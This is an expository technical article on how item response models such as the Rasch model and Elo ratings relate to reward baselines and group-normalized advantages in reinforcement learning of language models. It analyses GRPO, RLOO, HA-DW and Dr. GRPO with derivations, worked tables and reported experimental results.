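# Item response models as reward baselines in reinforcement learning of language models

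## What do a reward baseline and an item response model each do?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model generates answers and a training program changes its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model at this stage the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy. A *verifier* gives each rollout a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The verifier may be a program that checks the final answer or another model that judges it. A pass is unremarkable on a prompt that the policy almost always passes, so trainers subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt. They then update the weights in proportion to the difference, called the *advantage*.

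Educational testing has a similar estimation problem. The share of pupils who solve a problem depends on both the problem's difficulty and the pupils' ability. *Item response models* separate the two by assigning each test-taker a number for ability and each item a number for difficulty, and they compute the chance of a correct answer from both. A policy's pass rate on a prompt is analogous to a pupil's chance of answering an item correctly, so an item response model could in principle supply the baseline.

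### The policy gradient with a baseline

Let x be a prompt, y a rollout, π(y | x) the probability of that rollout under the policy, and r its reward. Training aims to raise the expected reward J = E[r]. Trainers usually cannot differentiate the verifier, but they can differentiate the policy's probabilities, and the policy gradient theorem makes that sufficient:

∇J = E[ r ∇log π(y | x) ]

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction of change that raises the probability of y fastest. In practice the trainer samples some rollouts, multiplies each one's direction by its reward, and averages. With a baseline B(x), the formula becomes

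∇J = E[ (r − B(x)) ∇log π(y | x) ]

(The capital letter keeps the baseline apart from b, the usual symbol for difficulty.)

The two formulas have the same expected value, and the proof takes one line. For a given prompt B(x) is a constant, so it comes out of the average:

E[ B(x) ∇log π(y | x) ] = B(x) Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x) = B(x) ∇ Σ π(y | x) = B(x) ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible responses, whose probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are. Moving B(x) outside the sum is valid only if the baseline does not vary with the sampled response. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) states that a baseline for language models may depend on the prompt, or on anything else that is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. The paper's method estimates the expected reward from the policy's internal states, some of which arise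 while the policy writes its response. To keep the gradient unbiased, the method samples two rollouts per prompt and takes each one's baseline from the internal states of the other.

A poor baseline that meets this condition therefore does not change the gradient estimate on average. It affects the noise, which is how far the estimate from a limited sample strays from the true gradient. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2001, Weaver and Tao (2013) trace the use of a baseline to Sutton, who in 1984 proposed the average reward as a sensible comparison point but gave no analytical reason for it.

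The exact answer is slightly different. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the baseline with the lowest variance is a weighted mean of rewards, in which rollouts with larger gradients count for more:

B*(x) = E[ |∇log π|² r ] / E[ |∇log π|² ]

Using a baseline B other than the variance-minimizing baseline B* adds variance equal to the average of |∇log π|² (B − B*)², so small errors in the baseline add very little variance. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) proves that B* equals the expected reward whenever the reward is uncorrelated with |∇log π|². *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly derives the expected reward as a baseline, using an independence assumption that turns the task into a least-squares problem, and adds that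 this choice comes close to the lowest possible variance.

The assumption can fail badly in very small problems. Dayan, whose 1990 result Weaver and Tao summarize, found that when a learner has only two possible actions, the best baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. Suppose a policy gives the right answer, with reward 1, with probability 0.9 and the only possible wrong answer, with reward 0, with probability 0.1. The expected reward is 0.9, but the best baseline is 0.1, which makes every sample yield exactly the true gradient. Subtracting 0.9 is noisier here than subtracting nothing, because the rare wrong answer has a large log-probability gradient, which is then multiplied by -0.9 instead of 0.

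Language models are usually far from this case, since a long response has a tiny probability whether it is right or wrong. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared gradient then grows in proportion to the length of the response, and B* becomes a length-weighted mean reward. For example, if half of the rollouts on a prompt pass, and passing ones run to 2,000 tokens and failing ones to 4,000, the length-weighted baseline is one third and the expected reward is one half. The baseline affects the variance only through the mean squared size of the gradient estimate, which is 12.5% above its minimum with the expected reward as baseline and 50% above it with no baseline.

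Experiments also suggest that the refinement helps only modestly. Hao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with the length-weighted baseline and compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that subtracts a simple average. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, single attempts succeeded 68.5% of the time, against 68.0% for GRPO. On the 2025 competition, the figures were 50.0% and 50.2%. The gap was wider when the model had 16 attempts at each 2025 problem (85.3% against 81.3%). However, GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of mean. For pass/fail rewards, the expected reward is the pass rate p, which is a reasonable target for a baseline.

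The true pass rate is unknown, and trainers estimate it in several ways:

- A *critic* is a learned model that predicts the expected reward from the prompt or from a partial response. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains one alongside the policy.
- A *group mean* is the average reward of the G rollouts that the policy produces for one prompt in one training step, as in GRPO.
- A *leave-one-out mean* is the average over the other G − 1 rollouts in the group, without the one under evaluation.
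- A *batch mean* is a single average over all prompts in the step. Weaver and Tao's running average of past rewards is an early relative.

The group mean does not quite satisfy the independence condition, because each rollout's own reward makes up 1/G of its baseline. This only scales the expected gradient for every prompt by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 with eight rollouts, without changing its direction. A leave-one-out mean avoids this scaling. Both means are noisy when the group is small.

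### Item response models

Hambleton (2025), in *Comparison of CTT and IRT*, dates item response theory to Lord's doctoral thesis, published as a monograph in 1952. Birnbaum introduced the logistic versions in technical reports of 1957 and 1958, and in 1960 Rasch published a book with several item response models. The theory appealed to testing specialists because it described people independently of which items they had answered, and items independently of who had answered them.

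The simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives the probability of a correct answer as

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are measured in log-odds on the same scale, and log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b, where p is the probability of passing. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The pass rate is 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty, 0.88 when it is two units above, and 0.12 when it is two units below. The same gain in ability therefore changes the pass rate most when the rate is near 0.5 and very little when it is near 0 or 1.

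Items can differ in more than difficulty. The *two-parameter* model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the item separates weak from strong test-takers:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

At θ = b the curve has slope a/4. The *three-parameter* model also adds a guessing floor c, the pass rate of a test-taker with no ability:

p = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, credits Lord with the structure of the two-parameter model and Birnbaum with the three-parameter model. Lord's version used a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, motivated the floor by supposing that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, and that a guess succeeds with probability c. With four answer options, pure chance would give c = 1/4, but van der Linden reports that estimates tend to be slightly lower. A policy that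 trains on multiple-choice prompts also has a floor, because it can guess correctly.

Whether the extra parameters are worth having is partly an empirical question. In five language tests taken by 3,805 people, Birnbaum found that the correlation between success on an item and total score varied across items at least five times as much as sampling error alone would produce. Multiple-choice items on paper tests clearly differ in discrimination, so the Rasch model is a simplification, but it has only one parameter to estimate per item, while the fullest version has three.

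How much does a single answer reveal about ability? Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which for the Rasch and two-parameter models is

I(θ) = a² p(1 − p)

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure of information to choose test questions for language models. The information peaks at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, sixteen items with a pass rate of 0.5 give a standard error of 0.5, while reaching the same precision with a pass rate of 0.95 takes about 84 items. The same formula gives the information about an item's difficulty, because p depends only on the gap between θ and b. For a pass/fail reward, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward, so the prompts that are most informative about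 ability are those on which rewards vary most.

Fitting the model means estimating abilities and difficulties from a table of passes and fails. In *joint* estimation, the statistician treats every ability and difficulty as an unknown number and finds the values that make the observed table most probable. Each new test-taker adds an unknown, and on a test of fixed length the difficulty estimates can remain biased however many people take it. In *marginal* estimation, the statistician assumes that abilities come from a common distribution, typically a bell curve, averages over it, and at first estimates only the item parameters. Van der Linden describes the assumed distribution as mostly arbitrary but notes that extensive simulation studies have found that the method recovers item parameters well.

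The scale has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every θ and every b changes no probability, so analysts have to fix a reference point. This matters when comparing a prompt's difficulty across separate fits, but not for a baseline, which uses only the difference θ − b.

### A match between solver and problem

Chess ratings use another form of this model. The Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo first described in 1928 for chess and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, gives each player i a strength λ and sets the probability that i beats j at σ(λᵢ − λⱼ). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, derive it from the Rasch model by treating the opponent as a test whose difficulty equals the opponent's strength. Conversely, the Rasch model is a Bradley–Terry model of a tournament in which solvers play problems, where the solver wins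 if it passes and the problem wins otherwise. Solvers never play each other, and neither do problems, so all comparisons within one side rely on common opponents on the other.

After each game, the Elo system changes a player's rating in proportion to the actual result minus the predicted one. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) treats Elo as an on-line update of the Bradley–Terry model and notes that the two predict results by equivalent rules, though people have traditionally fitted and used them differently. If a solver's attempt at a problem is treated as a game, the Elo correction is proportional to r − p. This is also the advantage in a policy gradient whose baseline is the true pass rate, so the same difference could be used to train the policy and update its rating.

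Researchers already rate language models in this way. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write mathematics problems for one another and fitted a Rasch model to 10,062 attempts on 559 valid problems. They estimated all abilities and difficulties jointly, with one model's rating as the reference point, and converted the results to the Elo scale, on which one log-odds unit equals about 174 points. For roughly 39% of the problems, every solver succeeded. Maximizing the Rasch likelihood alone would push the estimated difficulty of such a problem towards minus infinity, so they added a mild penalty on extreme difficulties. Prompts that a policy always passes or always fails cause the same issue in training.

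### Prompts as items, training steps as test-takers

The translation from testing to training is short.

| In testing | In training | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Prompt x | difficulty bₓ |
| Test-taker | Policy at training step t | ability θₜ |
| Marked answer | Rollout with its reward | r |
| Chance of a correct answer | Pass rate, and so the ideal baseline | σ(θₜ − bₓ) |

The last row uses the Rasch model. For a model with a guessing floor or unequal discriminations, the corresponding longer formula gives the ideal baseline. Each update changes the language model's weights, so the model at each training step is strictly a new test-taker, although very similar to the previous one.

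To see what the translation adds, suppose that prompt A has difficulty 0, prompt B has difficulty 1, and training raises the policy's ability from 0 at step 1 to 1 at step 2. The true pass rates are then as follows.

| | Step 1 (θ = 0) | Step 2 (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A (b = 0) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Prompt B (b = 1) | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Suppose a trainer tries prompt A at step 1 and a harder prompt B at step 2, and the pass rate is 50% both times because the policy has improved. The pass rate alone cannot separate an easier prompt from a stronger policy, because it depends only on the difference between the policy's ability θ and the prompt's difficulty b. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to benchmark studies that measure difficulty by the average failure rate of several models, since that average depends on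 how capable the models were.

More rollouts on the same two combinations would not help, but trying one of the prompts at both steps would. If the trainer also tries A at step 2 and finds a pass rate of 73%, then A's log-odds have risen from 0 to 1, and since the prompt has not changed, the policy's ability must have risen by one unit. B is therefore one unit harder than A, and the policy would have passed B about 27% of the time at step 1, a combination the trainer never tried. Real data would give these figures only with sampling error, but the same reasoning applies to thousands of prompts and steps.

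Suppose the trainer returns to prompt A at step 2 and uses the stored pass rate of 0.50 as its baseline. The true pass rate is now 0.73, so the advantage averages +0.23 instead of zero. The gradient estimate remains unbiased because the stored rate does not depend on the new rollout. However, if the size of the log-probability gradient is unrelated to the reward, the estimate's mean squared size is about 27% higher than with the correct baseline. A stored pass rate reflects the difficulty of each prompt but misses later changes in the policy's ability. A batch mean follows those changes but treats every prompt as equally difficult, so the step 2 mean of 0.62 over A and B is too low for A and too high for B. A joint model of ability and difficulty could use evidence of progress on other prompts to raise A's baseline to 0.73 before the policy attempts A again.

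The case for an item response model is weaker in training than in testing. Van der Linden points out that examiners can rarely ask a person the same question twice, since memory and learning would alter the ability being measured. Each combination of person and item therefore yields a single 0 or 1, and examiners can estimate the probability behind it only by pooling across people and items. A trainer can sample the same frozen policy on the same prompt as often as the budget allows. These rollouts are independent by construction, whereas independence between human test-takers' answers is an assumption. Pooling can therefore save a trainer rollouts, but it isn't necessary.

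The saving depends on whether a single ability number describes a language model well enough. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) offer some support in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, where they fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Given one random success and one random failure, the fitted model assigned the higher pass probability to the success 93.7% of the time. However, this was measured on the same data used to fit the model, and a version that gave every task the same difficulty still reached 71.5%. They also caution that fitted difficulty can reflect other features of a task, such as an overly strict checker, a flaw that makes the task impossible, or the agents' familiarity with it.

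Their agents were also separate systems with a wide range of abilities, whereas training follows one policy through many small changes, which may be uneven. If the policy improves at geometry but not at algebra, a single ability number will wrongly raise the baseline on algebra prompts too. This error makes the gradient noisier, but it does not change the expected direction of the update as long as the baseline estimate leaves out the rollout being evaluated.

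## How well does a group's average reward measure a prompt's difficulty?

GRPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the two best-known group baselines for language models, estimate the pass rate from scratch each time a prompt comes up, without an item response model. Suppose a trainer draws eight rollouts for one prompt and two pass. GRPO subtracts the group mean, 2/8, from all eight rewards. RLOO subtracts from each reward the mean of the other seven, so the baseline is 1/7 for a pass and 2/7 for a failure.

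| | Group mean (GRPO) | Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a pass | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 |
| Advantage of a failure | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.29 = −0.29 |

Each leave-one-out advantage is 8/7 of the corresponding group-mean advantage, so the methods differ only by the constant factor already noted. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that changing the learning rate therefore makes the two methods equivalent, as long as GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

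Zhou and colleagues also rewrite the leave-one-out gradient without any baseline. It equals the average, over all pairs of rollouts i and j in the group, of

½ (rᵢ − rⱼ) (∇log π(yᵢ | x) − ∇log π(yⱼ | x))

A pair of rollouts contributes to the update only when one passes and the other fails, and it then pushes the policy toward the pass and away from the failure. With two passes among eight rollouts, 12 of the 28 pairs contribute. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, 18% of pairs contribute on average.

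### A difficulty estimate without memory

One minus the group's mean reward is a simple measure of how hard a prompt is for the current policy, and some trainers use it. *The Overthinker's DIET* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) penalizes long answers more heavily on problems the policy usually solves. Its difficulty estimate needs no extra sampling, because GRPO and RLOO already draw the rollouts.

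In the Rasch model, the log-odds of the group mean estimate θ − b at that training step. Two passes in eight give log(2/6), or about −1.1. The estimate has no memory: the trainer discards it after the update, and the next estimate draws neither on the prompt's earlier results nor on the policy's results with other prompts. All the information comes from G pass/fail outcomes, so the standard error is

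√(p(1 − p) / G)

A *uniform* group, in which all rewards are equal, gives every rollout an advantage of zero. The chance of a *mixed* group, with at least one pass and one failure, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, these formulas give the following figures.

| True pass rate | Standard error of the group mean | Chance of a mixed group | Average group mean among mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
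| 0.01 | 0.035 | 8% | 0.129 |
| 0.1 | 0.106 | 57% | 0.176 |
| 0.3 | 0.162 | 94% | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 0.177 | 99% | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.106 | 57% | 0.824 |

At a pass rate of 0.1, the standard error is larger than the pass rate itself. About 43% of groups contain no pass, 38% contain one and 15% contain two, so the estimate is nearly always 0, 0.125 or 0.25. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. On the log-odds scale, a group with no passes gives an infinite estimate of the prompt's difficulty. Xu and colleagues encountered the same problem in the opposite direction, with mathematics problems that every solver passed.

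*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examines how much noise in sampled pass rates affects the sorting of prompts by difficulty, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 1,023 competition mathematics prompts. The researchers labelled a prompt hard if its sampled pass rate was at most 0.1, then estimated how well two independent evaluations of the same model would agree on which prompts were hard. They defined agreement as the number of prompts labelled hard by both evaluations divided by the number labelled hard by at least one. The predicted agreement is 0.63 with 8 rollouts per prompt and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts, and reaching 0.90 takes a projected 242. The researchers fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before collecting the data, and measured agreement was slightly higher than predicted in both cases (0.85 against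 a predicted 0.81 with 40 rollouts, and 0.87 against 0.84 with 64).

Repeated failure is also weak evidence that the policy cannot solve a prompt. Of 218 hard prompts that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

The number of rollouts needed would differ for another model or threshold, and a baseline can tolerate more error than a yes-or-no label. Zhou and colleagues prove that using the leave-one-out mean instead of the true pass rate adds an error to a prompt's gradient that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the group size. Unreliable labels may also do little harm in training. Chakma and colleagues compared two labelling rules that removed about 5% and 28% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy, but the experiment was too small to show that the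 rules are equivalent.

Larger groups measure each prompt better, but for the same number of rollouts they leave room for fewer prompts. With N rollouts per step, the mean squared error that Zhou and colleagues derive has roughly the form

(uG + v + w/G) / N

Here u reflects how much gradients differ between prompts, v is the noise that would remain even with the true pass rate as baseline, and w reflects the noise in the group mean. The error is smallest at G = √(w/u) for any N. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same three-part decomposition and reduces the choice of group size to estimating a ratio of variances. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used groups of 64 rollouts per prompt, while many later experiments use 8.

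### How common are uniform groups?

Many training prompts are either trivial or out of reach for the policy. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, sampled 16 rollouts per mathematics problem from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and found that pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, with relatively few in between. Some of the zeros came from the limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 42,000 tokens for 256 of the unsolved problems, the model solved a significant fraction of them. The group mean therefore measures difficulty under particular sampling conditions, and the same problem can appear harder under a tighter token limit.

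Chakma and colleagues counted uniform groups during training with eight rollouts per prompt. Groups were uniform 21% of the time for easy prompts, 53% for harder but learnable prompts, and 68% for prompts that Chen, He and Zhao had called "unlearnable" in an earlier 2026 paper because they improved so little. Across all these prompts, applying the formula for mixed groups to pass rates from before training gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.82 with the observed shares.

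A shortage of mixed groups only partly explains why some prompts improve slowly. About 22% of the "unlearnable" prompts had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly.

### A bias that exists only within mixed groups

Uniform groups are also behind a prominent claim that the group mean is a biased baseline. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, consider only mixed groups, since only these change the policy. Writing p̂ for the group mean, they show that

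E[p̂ | mixed] = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

Among groups with at least one success and one failure, the average reward p̂ is a biased estimate of the prompt's success probability p. On average, p̂ is too high when p is below 0.5 and too low when p is above 0.5, so the advantage r − p̂ is too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. With p = 0.1 and eight rollouts, p̂ averages 0.176 in these groups, which makes the advantage 0.076 too low on average.

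Excluding the all-fail groups causes the overestimate by removing the low estimates that would otherwise balance the high ones. If the pass rate p is below 1/G, the mean of every mixed group is too high, because it is at least 1/G. The average error is at most 1/G, and for a fixed pass rate it shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

In the latest version of the paper, the proof ends with the remark that the error averages to zero over all groups, mixed and uniform together. This greatly weakens the theorem's implications for training. The advantages in a uniform group are all zero, so dropping the group leaves the sum of the updates unchanged. If the trainer then averages over the remaining groups, every prompt's contribution to the gradient grows by the same factor. A prompt with p = 0.1 has an expected gradient about 1.76 times as large in its mixed groups as over all its groups, but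 only 57% of its groups are mixed, and the two effects cancel. Resampling the same prompt until a mixed group appeared would shift the balance between hard and easy prompts.

Separating passes from failures makes the point clearer. The average advantages for p = 0.1 and eight rollouts are as follows.

| | True advantage | Group mean, mixed groups only | Leave-one-out mean, mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
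| Pass | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| Failure | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.192 |

Yang and colleagues give the group-mean advantage of a pass in closed form:

E[r − p̂ | pass, mixed] = ((G − 1)/G) · (1 − p) / (1 − p^(G−1))

On a hard prompt, p^(G−1) is practically zero, so a correct answer receives (G − 1)/G of its true advantage, or 7/8 here. The group mean shrinks the expected gradient of every prompt by this same factor, regardless of difficulty. Even at p = 0.5, a correct answer in a mixed group receives 0.88 of its true advantage. A higher learning rate makes up the shortfall without an estimate of difficulty.

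Failures on the hard prompt receive too large a penalty in mixed groups. They receive none in all-fail groups, and the average over both kinds of group is −0.0875, again 7/8 of the true value of −0.100. With the leave-one-out mean, the penalty within mixed groups is even further from the true value, yet that baseline is unbiased over all groups, so a baseline can be wrong within mixed groups and still give a gradient that is exactly right on average.

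Yang and colleagues also tested for the bias empirically. They took 50 prompts from the MATH dataset on which exactly one of eight rollouts had passed, and sampled 128 rollouts for each. The pass rate was below 1/8 on 24 of these prompts, and on 15 of 50 from a second dataset. The group mean was therefore too high for fewer than half the prompts in each dataset, which looks more like ordinary sampling noise than a one-sided error.

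### HA-DW and its moving anchor

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps the group mean as the baseline and multiplies each advantage by a weight. The weight depends on an anchor C, a running average of the policy's pass rate over whole batches. After each step the trainer moves C toward the latest batch's pass rate, and moves it further if C has fluctuated a lot in recent steps. The published formula for the weights simplifies to

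pass: s · exp(C − p̂)
failure: s · exp(p̂ − C)

where s is a constant, 1.3 in the main experiments. Suppose that C is 0.5 and one of eight rollouts passes. The weight is 1.3 × e^0.375 = 1.89 for the pass and 1.3 × e^−0.375 = 0.89 for each failure. On prompts with a group mean above the anchor the pattern reverses, and failures get the larger weight.

These weights do not match the bias they are meant to correct. At p = 0.1, correcting the average error within mixed groups would require weights of about 1.14 for passes and 0.60 for failures. HA-DW is better understood as changing how much each prompt counts. With pass/fail rewards, reinforcing passes and discouraging failures move the policy in the same direction on average, toward a higher pass rate. The weights therefore change the size of a prompt's expected gradient but not its direction, at least before the algorithm clips large updates.

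With mean-centred advantages, eight rollouts, an anchor of C = 0.5 and s = 1, the expected gradient grows by about 29% at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but by only 1% at 0.5. If C rises to 0.7, the increase is about 55% at 0.1 and 9% at 0.9, so a higher anchor shifts the extra weight toward hard prompts.

Yang and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics questions with GRPO and two related algorithms, GSPO and DAPO. Adding HA-DW raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks in all nine combinations, by between 0.9 and 2.9 points. For Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7. Over five repeated runs, accuracy was higher with HA-DW on every benchmark, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. HA-DW also tends to lengthen responses, so the researchers compared the two methods with a limit of 120 million generated tokens. Accuracy was still higher with HA-DW, at 48.0 compared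 with 46.5. The difference shrank to 0.6 points when they flipped the rewards on some of the hard prompts.

Correcting the bias is probably not the main reason for the gain. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts cuts the error within mixed groups at p = 0.1 from 0.076 to 0.023, but it raised plain GRPO's average score only from 46.5 to 47.0.

An ablation on Qwen3-4B-Base helps isolate the anchor's contribution. Yang and colleagues replaced C with a fixed threshold and, in a separate experiment, varied s.

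| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 46.5 |
| HA-DW, threshold fixed at 0.4 | 48.1 |
| HA-DW, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 47.8 |
| HA-DW, threshold fixed at 0.6 | 48.0 |
| HA-DW, moving anchor, s = 1.3 | 48.7 |
| HA-DW, moving anchor, s = 1.0 | 47.4 |

A fixed threshold does not reflect the policy's current ability, yet it accounts for 1.3 to 1.6 points of the 2.2-point gain. The moving anchor adds the other 0.6 to 0.9 points. This difference may be real, since repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points on each benchmark. However, the paper reports no repeated runs for the fixed thresholds, and on two of the five benchmarks at least one fixed threshold beat the moving anchor.

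The constant s had a larger effect than the anchor. Lowering it from 1.3 to 1.0 reduced the score by 1.3 points and put the moving anchor below all three fixed thresholds. This is odd because s multiplies every advantage equally, regardless of difficulty. The experiments also used AdamW, which divides each update by a running measure of gradient size and should cancel most of a constant factor. With such a large unexplained effect in the same experiments, the gain of 0.6 to 0.9 points is weak evidence that tracking ability helps.

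The anchor is also a crude measure of ability because it averages raw pass rates. A batch of unusually hard prompts lowers it just as a weaker policy would, and HA-DW stores no information about individual prompts that could distinguish these two causes.

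## What does dividing by the group's spread do to easy and hard prompts?

After subtracting the group mean, standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k passes among G rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the resulting advantages:

pass: √((G − k)/k)
failure: −√(k/(G − k))

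For groups of eight, the division has the following effect.

| Passes in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass, before → after | Advantage of a failure, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 → 2.65 | −0.13 → −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 → 1.73 | −0.25 → −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 → 1.00 | −0.50 → −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.13 → 0.38 | −0.88 → −2.65 |

Dividing by the group's spread triples the advantages in a group whose answers are mostly right or mostly wrong, and doubles them in an evenly split group. The division therefore adjusts for difficulty a second time, after the baseline, and unlike a baseline, it changes the objective that training maximizes.

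### From a divisor to an objective

For a single prompt with pass rate p, the expected value of (r − B) ∇log π is ∇p for any valid baseline B. Dividing by a number s that depends on p changes this to ∇p / s. The gradient for that prompt keeps its direction, but the sum over many prompts changes direction because prompts with a smaller s get more weight.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show how to find the new objective. If training climbs the average of some increasing function f(p) over the prompts, the chain rule gives

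∇E[f(p)] = E[ f′(p) ∇p ]

The derivative f′(p) is thus the weight on each unit of pass-rate progress, and integrating a weight recovers the objective. Without division the weight is 1, so training climbs p itself. Dividing by the true standard deviation gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), whose integral is 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht add that dividing by the variance would give roughly the log-odds, because

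1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p)

is the derivative of log(p / (1 − p)). In the Rasch model, the log-odds equal θ − b.

| Divisor | Objective f(p) | Weight at p = 0.02 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 7.1 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Variance | log(p / (1 − p)) | 51 | 11.1 | 4 |

The weights are symmetric, so pass rates of 0.98 and 0.02 have the same weight. Suppose an update could raise either a hard prompt's pass rate from 0.02 to 0.12 or a medium prompt's from 0.50 to 0.60. Both changes add the same amount to the average pass rate, but the hard prompt's gain is 2.1 times as large as the medium prompt's on the arcsine scale and 4.7 times as large on the log-odds scale.

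Davis and Recht point out that with only one prompt, every increasing f gives the same problem, and that a policy flexible enough to solve every prompt has the same optimum under all of them. The choice of f affects the resulting policy when progress on one prompt reduces progress on another, or when training stops before the policy has solved every prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change where training ends up when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers. With this bonus, training settles on a mixture of two answers. The division shifted the predicted mixture by up to 0.19, and trained 9B models ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

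### Medium prompts still get the largest updates

A weight of 7.1 at p = 0.02 might suggest that hard prompts dominate GRPO's updates. They do not, because ∇p is itself small when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the GRPO update from a mixed group is exactly

standard deviation × (average ∇log π of the passes − average ∇log π of the failures)

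Without the division, the bracket is multiplied by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Dividing by the variance would leave only the bracket, so every mixed group would count equally. If the bracket is about the same size on every prompt, updates in very large groups have the following sizes.

| Divisor | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
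| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO therefore gives very easy and very hard prompts more relative weight than the plain pass-rate gradient does, but its updates are still largest at a pass rate of 0.5.

Small groups weaken the effect much further. At p = 0.02, a group of eight contains a pass only 15% of the time, and when it does, its standard deviation is at least 0.33 instead of the true 0.14. Averaged over all groups, the effective weight is about 2.6 instead of 7.1, against 1.9 at p = 0.5. A unit of progress on the hard prompt thus counts about 1.4 times as much as on the medium one, compared with about 3.0 times with 64 rollouts and 3.6 times under the large-group formula. Yang and colleagues likewise find that the advantages of correct answers to hard prompts remain too low after the division. Computed from the true pass rate of 0.02, the advantage of a pass would be 7, but a group of eight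 can give it at most 2.65.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Each problem's pass rate was measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. In very large groups, dividing by the group's spread raises the share of the gradient that comes from prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

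The same simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own parameter. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with division by the group's spread and 0.88 without it. Because no prompt could interfere with another, this gap is a difference in learning speed. Some of it may come from the division enlarging every update, including those on medium prompts.

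### A bias or a step size?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They derived the policy gradient for expected reward from first principles and found no standard deviation in it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which they call a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that rescaling advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but trainers usually apply one scale to a whole batch, which doesn't change the balance between prompts. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

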